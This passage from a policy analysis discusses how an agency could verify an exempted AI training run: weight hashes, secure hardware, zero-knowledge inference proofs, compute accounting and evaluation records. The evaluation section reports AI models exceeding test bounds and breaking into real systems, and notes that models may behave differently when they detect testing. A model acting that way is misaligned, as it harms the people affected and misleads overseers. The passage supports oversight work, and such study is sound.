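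The proposal covers projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, so it would not cover the example run, with 1,000 chips for three weeks. The cluster would work as well for a smaller model, but nobody has yet built one that rival states trust. Baker and colleagues list building one among the open engineering problems.

Baker and colleagues also describe a low-tech arrangement for interviews with a developer's staff. The developer loads its training code and records onto a personal computer. An employee checks the records while representatives of both sides supervise without seeing the screen. The inspectors may take away only a hash, to confirm that the records match those declared elsewhere. Baker and colleagues expect that weights would typically need a cluster. Running a large model does need one, but a single computer with a big enough drive can hash the example file.

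For a model like the example, a lodged hash and supervised inspection seem the best default. Inspectors can start with existing equipment, and Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access can often replace technical methods that are not ready. Depositing the weights has one clear advantage. The agency could still test the model, or compare it with a suspected descendant, after the developer had gone bankrupt or claimed to have lost the file.

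Encryption would make a deposit of the weights less dangerous. The developer, the agency and a third party could each hold part of the key, and any two parts would unlock the file. A thief who broke into the agency would then get nothing usable. Inspectors would have to watch the encryption, because an encrypted model looks the same as encrypted noise.

### Secure hardware

Some AI chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties combine secret data without showing it to each other. The developer supplies encrypted weights and the agency supplies encrypted test questions. Only a program that both have approved can decrypt them, and it does so inside the chip. The program could hash the weights, compare the hash with the lodged code, run the test and release the score. The chip signs the result to confirm which program produced it. Companies including Nvidia,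 Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of this feature. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used the technology for confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

They also expect that attackers could break current versions, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a well-resourced state. Weights are especially hard to protect. In *Part III* of a study of tamper-resistant AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out that a thief might need to compromise only one chip to extract a powerful model, while a developer trying to evade training rules would have to compromise many.

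Recent experience with commercial services is not reassuring either. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign that planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for their use. Afterwards, the model marketplace OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs models only on protected hardware. The leak may have been outside that hardware, elsewhere in the providers' systems, but a developer would still want to know about it before sending its weights to such a machine.

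The developer could fake results if the hardware is on its premises, but moving the hardware to the agency would put the weights at risk of theft. Keeping the hardware with the developer, under seals and cameras, at least avoids creating another copy of the weights elsewhere.

### Proofs about hidden weights

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data or relying on a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that ties the developer to one set of weights, much as a hash does. The developer can then prove that those weights produced each answer the model gives.

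Until recently this was far too slow for large models. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkGPT, took 147.7 seconds to produce a proof for 64 tokens that took less than a tenth of a second to generate, a slowdown of about 1,560 times.

In November 2026 Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports the performance figures in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The commitment takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. After that, one H100 processes about 110 tokens a second, roughly 72 to 94 times slower per chip than running the model normally. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and one processor thread can check it in 21 seconds. In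 *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers only one token, the model's top choice after the given text. That is enough for a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter, though it is a serious limit for a chatbot's customers. Proving Maverick's answers to 1,000 questions of up to about 1,000 tokens each would take roughly two and a half hours on one H100. If the time grows with the number of active parameters, the example model would need four to five hours. The agency could then confirm the score without ever receiving the weights.

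Other systems trade some of FlashProve's advantages for different ones. Solberg's Sable proves an entire reply, including any random choices among tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters, a proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents. But Sable does not hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that a proof of this type would leak a closed model after about 20,000 uses.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces the full proof with spot checks on a hash tree. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the developer commits to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, while an older zero-knowledge system needed more than six minutes to prove it. However, the proof contains the pieces of the weights being checked, so the method suits supervised inspection better than publication.

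Checkpoints are harder because there are so many of them. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system for proofs about training, tested on models of up to 13 billion parameters, in which committing to a model's weights takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, on the same hardware, one checkpoint of the example model would take more than eight hours, and 200 would take more than two months. A plain hash tree could instead cover all the checkpoints, with proofs only for a few that the agency chose.

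FlashProve and Sable both prove statements about a whole-number version of the model. They need one because ordinary AI arithmetic rounds at each step, so the same weights can give slightly different results on different chips. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that developers do not run this whole-number version. Song's system instead checks the ordinary calculation by sampling parts of it, but its full version, which keeps the weights hidden, has so far run only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. Its default settings would also let a developer skip almost half of the computation without detection, and stricter settings require up to 6.6 times the resources.

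Song's objection is less serious for the agency than for a paying customer, because the agency can ask for test scores from both versions. Solberg found that the whole-number versions of two models with 30 to 33 billion parameters scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests.

The bigger difficulty is that these proofs are not tied to the hash in the final report. Sable's proofs don't involve the original 16-bit file, so a developer could submit the hash of one model and base its proofs on another. To prevent that, inspectors would have to watch the developer hash the original file, convert it and compute the commitment in a single session. With FlashProve, the commitment for the example model would take about 23 minutes if the time grows with the total number of parameters, so inspectors could supervise all three steps on the day the run ends.

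## Reporting the compute actually used

The developer of the example model planned a run of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP under a cap of 2 × 10^24. Whether the actual total stayed under the cap depends on what happened during the run and on which operations the agency counts.

### Why the final figure differs from the estimate

When a chip fails, the developer restarts training from the last checkpoint, and all the chips repeat the work they had done since then. If 1,000 chips save a checkpoint every two hours, an average failure wastes an hour of work on each chip, or 1,000 chip-hours, plus the time it takes to restart.

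A developer may also continue past the planned end because the model is still improving. Another trillion tokens would add 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP to the example run and use up nine-tenths of the room under the cap. Post-training is even harder to predict, since developers decide how much to do after they have seen the model. If it takes 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP here, the total without the extra tokens comes to 1.95 × 10^24, which leaves 5 × 10^22 under the cap. That much post-training is above the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^23, so the exemption would have to allow it.

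Many developers also train on text generated by another model. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, a third of what training takes. If a model with 30 billion active parameters generated a trillion tokens for the example run, that would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly more than the developer has left. Engineers also often start from a checkpoint, try a change, dislike the result and go back. The abandoned training still used compute, even though none of it is in the finished model.

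### What to count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally include in that total all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends a narrower count, mainly of operations that directly change the final model's weights.

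| Computing | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training of the final model | Count | Count |
| Training text written by another model | Count, including discarded text, unless the text is public | Leave out if other runs could reuse the text |
| Existing models built into the new one | Add the computing that trained them | Count only the largest |
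| Training a "teacher" model that the new one imitates | Leave out | Leave out |
| Abandoned experiments | Leave out | Leave out |

The choice of rule can decide whether the developer broke the law. If the developer used the trillion machine-written tokens, its total is 2.01 × 10^24 FLOP under the Commission's rule, just over the cap, and 1.95 × 10^24 under the narrower rule. The Commission's exception for public text also leaves a loophole, because the developer could get back under the cap by publishing the trillion tokens, without changing the model.

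The Commission wrote its guidelines to decide which companies have extra duties, so it can tolerate rough figures. It accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. For the example model, 30% is 5.85 × 10^23 FLOP, almost twelve times the compute it had left under the cap. An exemption with a hard cap would need its own definition of which compute counts and a much smaller margin.

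The final report could prevent many disputes by listing each kind of computing on its own line, including the kinds that do not count towards the cap. Abandoned branches especially should have their own line, because they leave weights behind. For example, a developer might train a model to 90% of the planned length, finish it in two different ways, and keep the better version. Both sets of rules let the developer ignore the rejected ending, but the rejected weights may be nearly as capable as the ones it kept.

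Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify the regulator before training, send details when training is complete and report again when the model is final. An exemption holder could likewise declare the compute used for pre-training on the day that run ends, and add the compute used for post-training once that has finished.

### Two ways to calculate the total

The first method starts from the model:

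training compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. This count leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in the same text, which is small unless the texts are very long.

Small differences in counting conventions can greatly change the reported total. A developer that used all 240 billion parameters instead of the 30 billion active ones would report 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times too many. One that counted a multiplication and an addition as a single operation would report half the correct figure. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a database of training runs, counts them as two.

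The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak that the run achieves. An H100's peak is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would need about 53 days for pre-training, or 1.26 million chip-hours.

That is much longer than the three weeks that follow from the MIRI draft's figures. Those figures imply about 10^15 useful operations per second from each chip, roughly the entire 16-bit peak. No real run achieves that, so the draft presumably assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which has a peak about twice as high. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that trains in 8 bits can declare twice as much compute for the same chip-hours. The final report would therefore have to give the number format for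 each phase.

Utilisation is the least certain figure. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Across that range, the compute from 1.26 million H100-hours could be between 0.9 × 10^24 and 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

They recommend that developers report both calculations, so that a regulator can look for discrepancies. But the two may not be independent. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying tokens processed per second by six times the active parameters, then dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. If the developer puts that utilisation into the hardware formula, the result will always agree with the model formula, even when the token count is false.

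To get an independent figure, inspectors could run the approved code on the developer's chips for an hour and measure its speed. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 chips should process about 2.2 million tokens per second. The inspectors could then calculate how long processing 10 trillion tokens should have taken and compare this with the site's records of chip use.

### A gap of 330,000 chip-hours

Suppose the exempted data centre's logs show 1.8 million H100-hours from the start of the run to the end of post-training. Post-training used the chips at only 20% of their peak, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently than pre-training does.

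| | FLOP | Utilisation | Million H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1.8 × 10^24 | 40% | 1.26 |
| Post-training | 1.5 × 10^23 | 20% | 0.21 |
| Declared work | 1.95 × 10^24 | | 1.47 |
| Site logs | | | 1.80 |
| Unexplained | up to 4.6 × 10^23 | 40% | 0.33 |

If the chips spent the unexplained hours training at 40% utilisation, the true total would be about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth above the cap. They could do twice as much computation in those hours using 8-bit arithmetic. The developer could break the cap by misusing only about 35,000 of the unexplained hours, so the agency has to account for all but 2% of the hours in the log.

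The gap may have an innocent explanation, and different records would support different explanations.

| Possible explanation | Breach? | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chips were broken, idle or held as spares | No | Repair records and power readings |
| The run crashed and repeated work | No | Failure log and repeated step numbers in the training log |
| Training was slower than declared | No | Tokens processed per second, compared with a timed test |
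| Staff tested or used the model | No | Job records naming the user, the model and the test |
| Training went on past the declared end | Yes | Later checkpoints and data records beyond 10 trillion tokens |
| The developer trained a second model | Yes | Weights that match no declared hash, and heavy traffic between chips outside the declared dates |
| The chips wrote training text for another model | Depends on the exemption | Stored text and outgoing file transfers |

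Simple arithmetic can rule out some explanations for the gap. If each crash made all 1,000 chips repeat an hour of work and spend another hour restarting, crashes would explain the whole gap only if there had been more than 160 of them, or about two a day over the 75 days that the logs cover. The failure log would show whether there were that many.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a log that would make such checks easier, in which AI companies record all their computing in chip-hours. Each research job's entry would identify its owner, chip type, time window, code, data and any other jobs it had started. The company would estimate how much of its hardware was idle, publish a breakdown every two weeks or so, and have an outside auditor check it. In their illustrative breakdown, 7% of computing is idle. At that rate, idle chips would account for about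 126,000 chip-hours in the example, less than half the gap.

A site log cannot include chips that the developer rented elsewhere. Dean and Larsen count outside computing among the loopholes that worry them most, partly because it can distort a company's figures without anyone intending to deceive. Erben and colleagues suggest using cloud companies' records of what their customers ran, but note that regulators may need new legal powers to get the records.

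### Re-running parts of the training

Even a complete log could be false. One way to test it is to repeat some of the training. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which the developer saves snapshots of the weights during training and records how it got from each one to the next. An inspector picks two snapshots, loads the earlier one, runs the declared code on the declared data and checks whether the result matches the later one. The agency should already have hashes of the snapshots, so that the developer cannot invent a training history afterwards.

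The 200 checkpoints divide the example run into stretches of about 9 × 10^21 FLOP each. Repeating one stretch takes about 6,300 H100-hours, or a little over two and a half days on 100 chips, and costs about $13,000 at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. If the developer had fabricated a tenth of the stretches, repeating five at random would detect the fabrication about 41% of the time. Repeating twenty would raise the chance of detection to 89% and the cost to about $250,000.

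Saving checkpoints more often would shorten the stretches of training between them, so repeating each one would take less compute. But to resume training, an inspector needs both the weights and the running averages that common training methods keep for every parameter. The full state of the example model would take up roughly three terabytes, so two thousand checkpoints would fill about six petabytes. Each checkpoint from late in training would also be a nearly finished model that needs guarding.

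Because of rounding differences between chips, the repeated stretch of training will also rarely match the original exactly. The inspector has to allow some difference, and a dishonest developer could try to hide changes within that allowance. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-runs as an unsolved problem. The inspector would also need a trusted cluster to keep the developer's code and data secret.

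Most importantly, repeating the declared work does not detect undeclared work on the same chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore treat this repetition as one step in "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of what every chip did, and inspectors verify as much of it as they can. The operator must then show that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation, which in the example means fewer than about 35,000.

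### Power, network and chip records

Electricity use is the easiest way to check whether chips were idle. An H100 draws up to 700 watts when busy and far less when idle. If the chips had been training at full power during the 330,000 unexplained chip-hours, they would have used about 230 megawatt-hours, which should be visible on the site's own meters.

It is much harder to tell from power readings what busy chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart think that classifying work this way would probably be difficult if a state were trying to deceive inspectors, though temporary access to the code might make it feasible. Inspectors could then record the power use of known jobs and compare the rest against it. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors re-run a sample of the declared jobs to confirm them, then check that all the declared jobs together add up to the computing implied by the power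 readings. They note that someone still has to work out what utilisation and power use to expect from a given job.

Network traffic is more revealing, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data. Baker and colleagues suggest devices that would intercept this traffic and compare it with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart favour the simpler precaution of limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only enough outside bandwidth to receive questions and send answers. If the developer ran evaluations and handled everyday use on such groups, the agency could worry much less about unexplained hours there, since the chips could not efficiently join a large training run.

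Some chips could also log their own activity through built-in security features. Baker and colleagues expect this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they warn that insecure chips may need replacing first. They also write that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or stress-tested. Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews need much less preparation. Through them, an engineer who had worked on a secret second run could explain how the missing hours were used.

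There is little evidence on how accurate these checks would be. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic system of logs would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were trying hard to cheat. The 6% figure is their estimate and was not measured in a trial.

Even if they are right, 6% of the example's 1.8 million hours is 108,000, three times what the developer would need to break the cap. The problem is worse for large companies. A company with 100,000 H100s uses about 219 million chip-hours in three months, and 6% of that is enough for ten runs like the example. It would be safer to require exempted runs to take place in a separate data centre with no other work.

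### Estimates from outside

The agency needs the developer's figure for a secret model because outsiders would have to guess the number of parameters, tokens and chips, and how long the chips ran. Outsiders already publish compute estimates for well-known models. Epoch AI uses the same two methods a developer would, and it prefers to count operations when it can because hardware-based estimates usually require assumptions.

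*My picture of the present in AI* includes a typical calculation of the training compute for Anthropic's Mythos model. It assumes 300 megawatts of computing (equivalent to about 200,000 H100s), 8-bit arithmetic, three months of training and 40% utilisation, which gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The arithmetic is sound, but every input is an assumption, and halving any one of them halves the result.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that many of the models had taken far less, according to a Chinese report on the disclosure, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

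The reaction to Anthropic's disclosure on the web forum LessWrong shows how little information outsiders had. backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure includes post-training. In reply, Vladimir Nesov, who had estimated 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models, revised that estimate's assumptions and now guesses that Anthropic trained a smaller model, on fewer tokens per parameter, in 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic, and with about half as many chips. Nesov's old assumptions had fitted the public evidence well enough before the disclosure.

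Nesov also noted that "most" allows exceptions, and suspects that Mythos and the related Fable models took more than 10^26. So the estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 for Mythos could still be roughly right, but only Anthropic knows the actual figure.

Something similar had happened the year before. In a note published by Willison (2025), a writer reports that after an article appeared, Anthropic got in touch to explain that its Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model.

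Financial records are even less useful for a run as small as the example. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, the example model's declared work would cost about $3 million, or 0.03% of that quarter's spending.

As another outside check, Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. Anthropic's disclosure suggests this would produce false alarms, since outsiders who saw strong models inferred more compute than the company had used. A suspicious result could still justify an inspection, but it would be weak evidence of a violation.

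### What the total leaves out about capability

Even if the agency solved all of these problems and knew that training the example model had taken exactly 1.95 × 10^24 FLOP, it would know little about what the model could do.

Post-training has a large effect relative to the compute it uses. Erben and colleagues describe a version of Llama with 405 billion parameters that was trained briefly on pairs of better and worse answers. This training took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or one eighty-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model, and raised the model's average score from 58.2 to 61.2.

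Training a model to reason at length can do much more. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. On Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many tests, GPT-4o scores 127, o1 scores 142.5 and the later o3 scores 149, according to 机器之心. All three models are almost equally good at predicting text, which is what pre-training teaches.

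The example developer has set aside 8% of its pre-training compute total for post-training. It could produce an ordinary chatbot or a far stronger reasoning model with the same declared total, depending on how it uses that 8%. The report should therefore list reinforcement learning compute on its own line.

Because algorithms keep improving, a fixed cap also allows more capable models over time. In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP to focus on the most advanced models. Anthropic says that threshold would have excluded most of the Claude models released in 2026. Since June, Anthropic has been calling on regulators to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25, 机器之心 reports.

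Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on any single run. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, AI-generated data and reinforcement learning. Under the Commission's rules, failed experiments do not count towards a model's total, even if their lessons make the final run much more efficient. A developer could use ten times as much compute as the cap allows on small experiments and still truthfully report that the exempted run stayed within the cap.

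The report could also include pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies set common limits based partly on it. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computing, and developers can measure it before post-training begins. Kaplan objects that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning and is too easy to manipulate. A developer could raise the loss without weakening the finished model, for instance by changing how training winds down. Customers do not pay for low pre-training loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. To make a finished model look weak in tests of its abilities, however, the developer would have to release a worse product or lie about the results.

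## Reporting the final evaluation results

The agency cannot tell from the compute total what the example model can do, so the final report also needs test results. A score alone would not be enough, since a model may fail a hacking test because it lacks the skill or because the testers gave it a single attempt and no tools.

### A UK test of two OpenAI models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a well-documented test in December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no planted weak point for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network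 with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it. Leaving that run out would hardly have changed the result. But a developer free to drop runs without explanation could also drop those in which its model did something alarming.

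Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. AISI used a pre-release version without the cyber safeguards, and warned that the results do not reflect how the model performs in public use. But the results without safeguards matter most for a report on weights, because some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers on the developer's servers, and someone who stole the weights would not have to run them.

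Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that two other conditions made the test easier. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures suggest that the head start alone was not enough to solve the test. The lack of defenders is probably the bigger limitation, since a real company's staff would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical attack.

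### What to record

A closing evaluation record for the example model would need at least as much detail. The entries below are invented, for one hacking test.

| Item | Possible entry | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Hash of the final weights | Testing a weaker model |
| Safeguards | Off | Mistaking a refusal for inability |
| Tools | Command line and programming software, no internet | Results that no one can compare or repeat |
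| Prompts | Full text of all instructions | Hints, or instructions to hold back |
| Attempts | 300 started, 299 completed, 1 hardware failure | Dropping inconvenient runs |
| Limit per attempt | 1 million tokens | Stopping the model too early |
| Preparation | Two engineers spent three weeks improving the prompts and tools | A low score from lack of effort |
| Testers | Agency staff, with the developer's engineers running the chips | Hidden conflicts of interest |
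| Results | Score, full transcripts and known faults in the setup | Conclusions that no one can check |

Elicitation, which means preparing a model to perform as well as it can in an evaluation, needs its own entry in the report. The developer may prefer a low score because it makes the exemption easier to keep, and nobody can tell from the score whether the engineers tried hard.

The number of attempts matters because a model can behave differently each time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses another AISI test, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. If every run carried the same risk, there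 was a 79% chance that a single run would not show this behaviour, and about a 10% chance that none of ten runs would.

Showing that a model cannot do something takes more attempts than showing that it can. Suppose the example model fails a test 12 times out of 12. A model with a 22% chance of success would also fail 12 times in a row about one time in twenty, so the result cannot rule out success rates up to about 22% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 failures in a row. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run, those runs would cost about $50,000 in computing.

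### Raw results as well as conclusions

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a long argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models is low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has since reviewed two parts of it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training in good behaviour. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling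 out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version of the report also included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An agency that received only the developer's conclusions could overestimate the developer's monitoring.

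METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk from AI automating AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that evidence had been redacted. But it noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

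Under a moratorium, a developer would have an even better reason not to publish such details, because they could help someone break the ban. The final report could therefore have a public summary, while the agency's staff read the full record.

Full transcripts also make it possible to correct the record later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests in which the company told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet, and it broke into real systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, and in July it reported three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing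 else as serious.

Anthropic could not have found the January incident in August if it had kept only scores. Even an honest summary written at the time would have included the false claim that the model had no internet access. The developer should therefore include network logs from the test with its description of the setup.

Transcripts can be dangerous too, since a successful hacking test leaves step-by-step instructions for an attack. The developer could keep them on its premises, let inspectors read them there, and give the agency their hash. Even a complete set may not show how a model behaves outside tests, because the model may behave differently when it detects one.

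Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic chose METR, could redact its work, and has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. An agency could apply the same standards to outside testers, but it would need to choose the testers itself and set the terms of their access.

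### Article XIII of the MIRI draft

Under Article XIII, agency officials would run the tests themselves, either at the agency's facilities or in monitored data centres. Testing in a monitored data centre seems better for the example model because the developer would not have to send a copy of the weights elsewhere. The agency would decide which tests to require and how to conduct them.

The article covers models produced by declared training "within the limits of Article IV". A reluctant developer could argue that this excludes the example model, which took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. The agency could reply that Article IV also provides for exemptions, but it would be simpler to make testing a condition of each exemption.

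The agency may tell member states which tests it ran and give them a summary of the results. No state gains access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. The Director-General may release details to states or the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. But the agency also passes everything on to the United States and China, so the detailed results would be hidden from most member states but not from the two whose companies are most likely to compete with the developer.

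Scher and colleagues cite START I, a nuclear arms treaty, as a precedent. The two sides shared almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any playback equipment and formatting details needed to interpret it. For a model, the equivalent would be the transcripts and the software and settings needed to repeat the test.

Article XIII is mainly meant to show whether the treaty's limits still make sense. If the example model was far more capable than expected, the agency could lower the training thresholds for everyone, unless the Executive Council vetoed the change. It could also tighten the rules on chip clusters, chip monitoring and research. Other companies hoping to train models would therefore also prefer a low score, which is a good reason for agency officials to do the elicitation.

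Article XIII does not set a date for the tests or list what a record must contain, so the terms of the exemption would have to do both.

### Reports that developers already owe

Developers can choose to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following its Code of Practice. Those with the most powerful models who follow the Code send the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report that describes the model, how they assessed and reduced its risks, and why they consider those risks acceptable. The report is due around the time the model goes on the market, and the developer has to keep it up to date.

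American state laws instead require developers to publish transparency reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a bipartisan federal draft with the laws in California and New York and with an Illinois bill then awaiting signature. The draft's reporting rules largely match theirs. A developer would have to publish a report before or when it deployed a new or substantially modified model. The report would cover the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, risk assessments, outside involvement and steps to reduce risk.

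A developer could apparently provide all of that without revealing how many times it ran a test or what tools the model had. Such a report may still help customers, but the agency could not use it to repeat the tests.

The federal draft's audit reports would be more useful to the agency. Every six months, a licensed auditor with access to unredacted material would describe the period covered, the evidence, the methods and any limits on the assessment. If new information or an unexpected ability cast doubt on an earlier finding, the auditor might have to file a supplement. The Illinois bill also requires outside audits, but it has no licensing system for auditors.

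The example model is too small for any of these rules to apply, since even the EU's threshold is about five times its total training compute. The rules also generally tie the report's timing to the model's release, while a final report would be due when the training run ended.

### Why results go out of date

A model's weights do not change in storage, but people can find better ways to use them. Scher and colleagues give the example of a new prompting method that makes an old model perform much better on a critical test. Better tools can also help, so a model that failed a hacking test with only a command line might pass once connected to software that keeps notes, divides up the work and checks each step.

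Extra computing also helps, even without a new idea. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, someone who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

The holder of a stray copy could make far more attempts than the agency. At 10% utilisation, sixteen H100s running the example model would generate about 26,000 tokens a second, or 830 billion a year, enough for 830,000 attempts at a million tokens each. If the model succeeded once in 100,000 attempts, the agency's 299 test runs would almost certainly all fail, but the holder could expect about eight successes in a year.

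This calculation applies best to problems that someone can work on in private, such as finding a flaw in a copied program. Thousands of failed attacks on a live network would probably alert its defenders. Results can also come to overstate the danger as software companies fix the flaws that a model once exploited.

Tests also go out of date. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the Zero Energy test to last much longer, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run. Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have also reached their ceiling, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the test cannot measure how much a new technique has improved the model.

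Outdated results are especially serious when the case for safety depends on what a model cannot do. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that Anthropic's risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities. If the agency accepted the example model for the same reason, it would need to revisit that judgement whenever someone found a way to get better performance from the weights.

### Testing the same weights again

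The agency could require new tests at fixed intervals as long as any copy of the weights exists, in addition to those it requires after a fine-tune. A model cannot have learned the answers to questions written after its training ended, so new tests of these older weights would avoid the contamination that makes many newer models' scores unreliable.

Developers would object to the cost, though computing would be a small part of it. If an attempt cost as much as one of GPT-6.2 Astra's, each yearly repeat of the 299 attempts would cost less than 2% of what it cost to train the example model. Staff and new tests would cost more than computing, since Zero Energy alone took five months to build. The agency could spread the expense by sharing a new test among all exemption holders, but the test would then be more likely to leak.

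The more serious objection is that the questions and results could leak, as well as the weights. If the questions leaked, other developers could train on them, and someone could slip the answers into the example model's prompts. A thief might use the results to identify the model most worth stealing.

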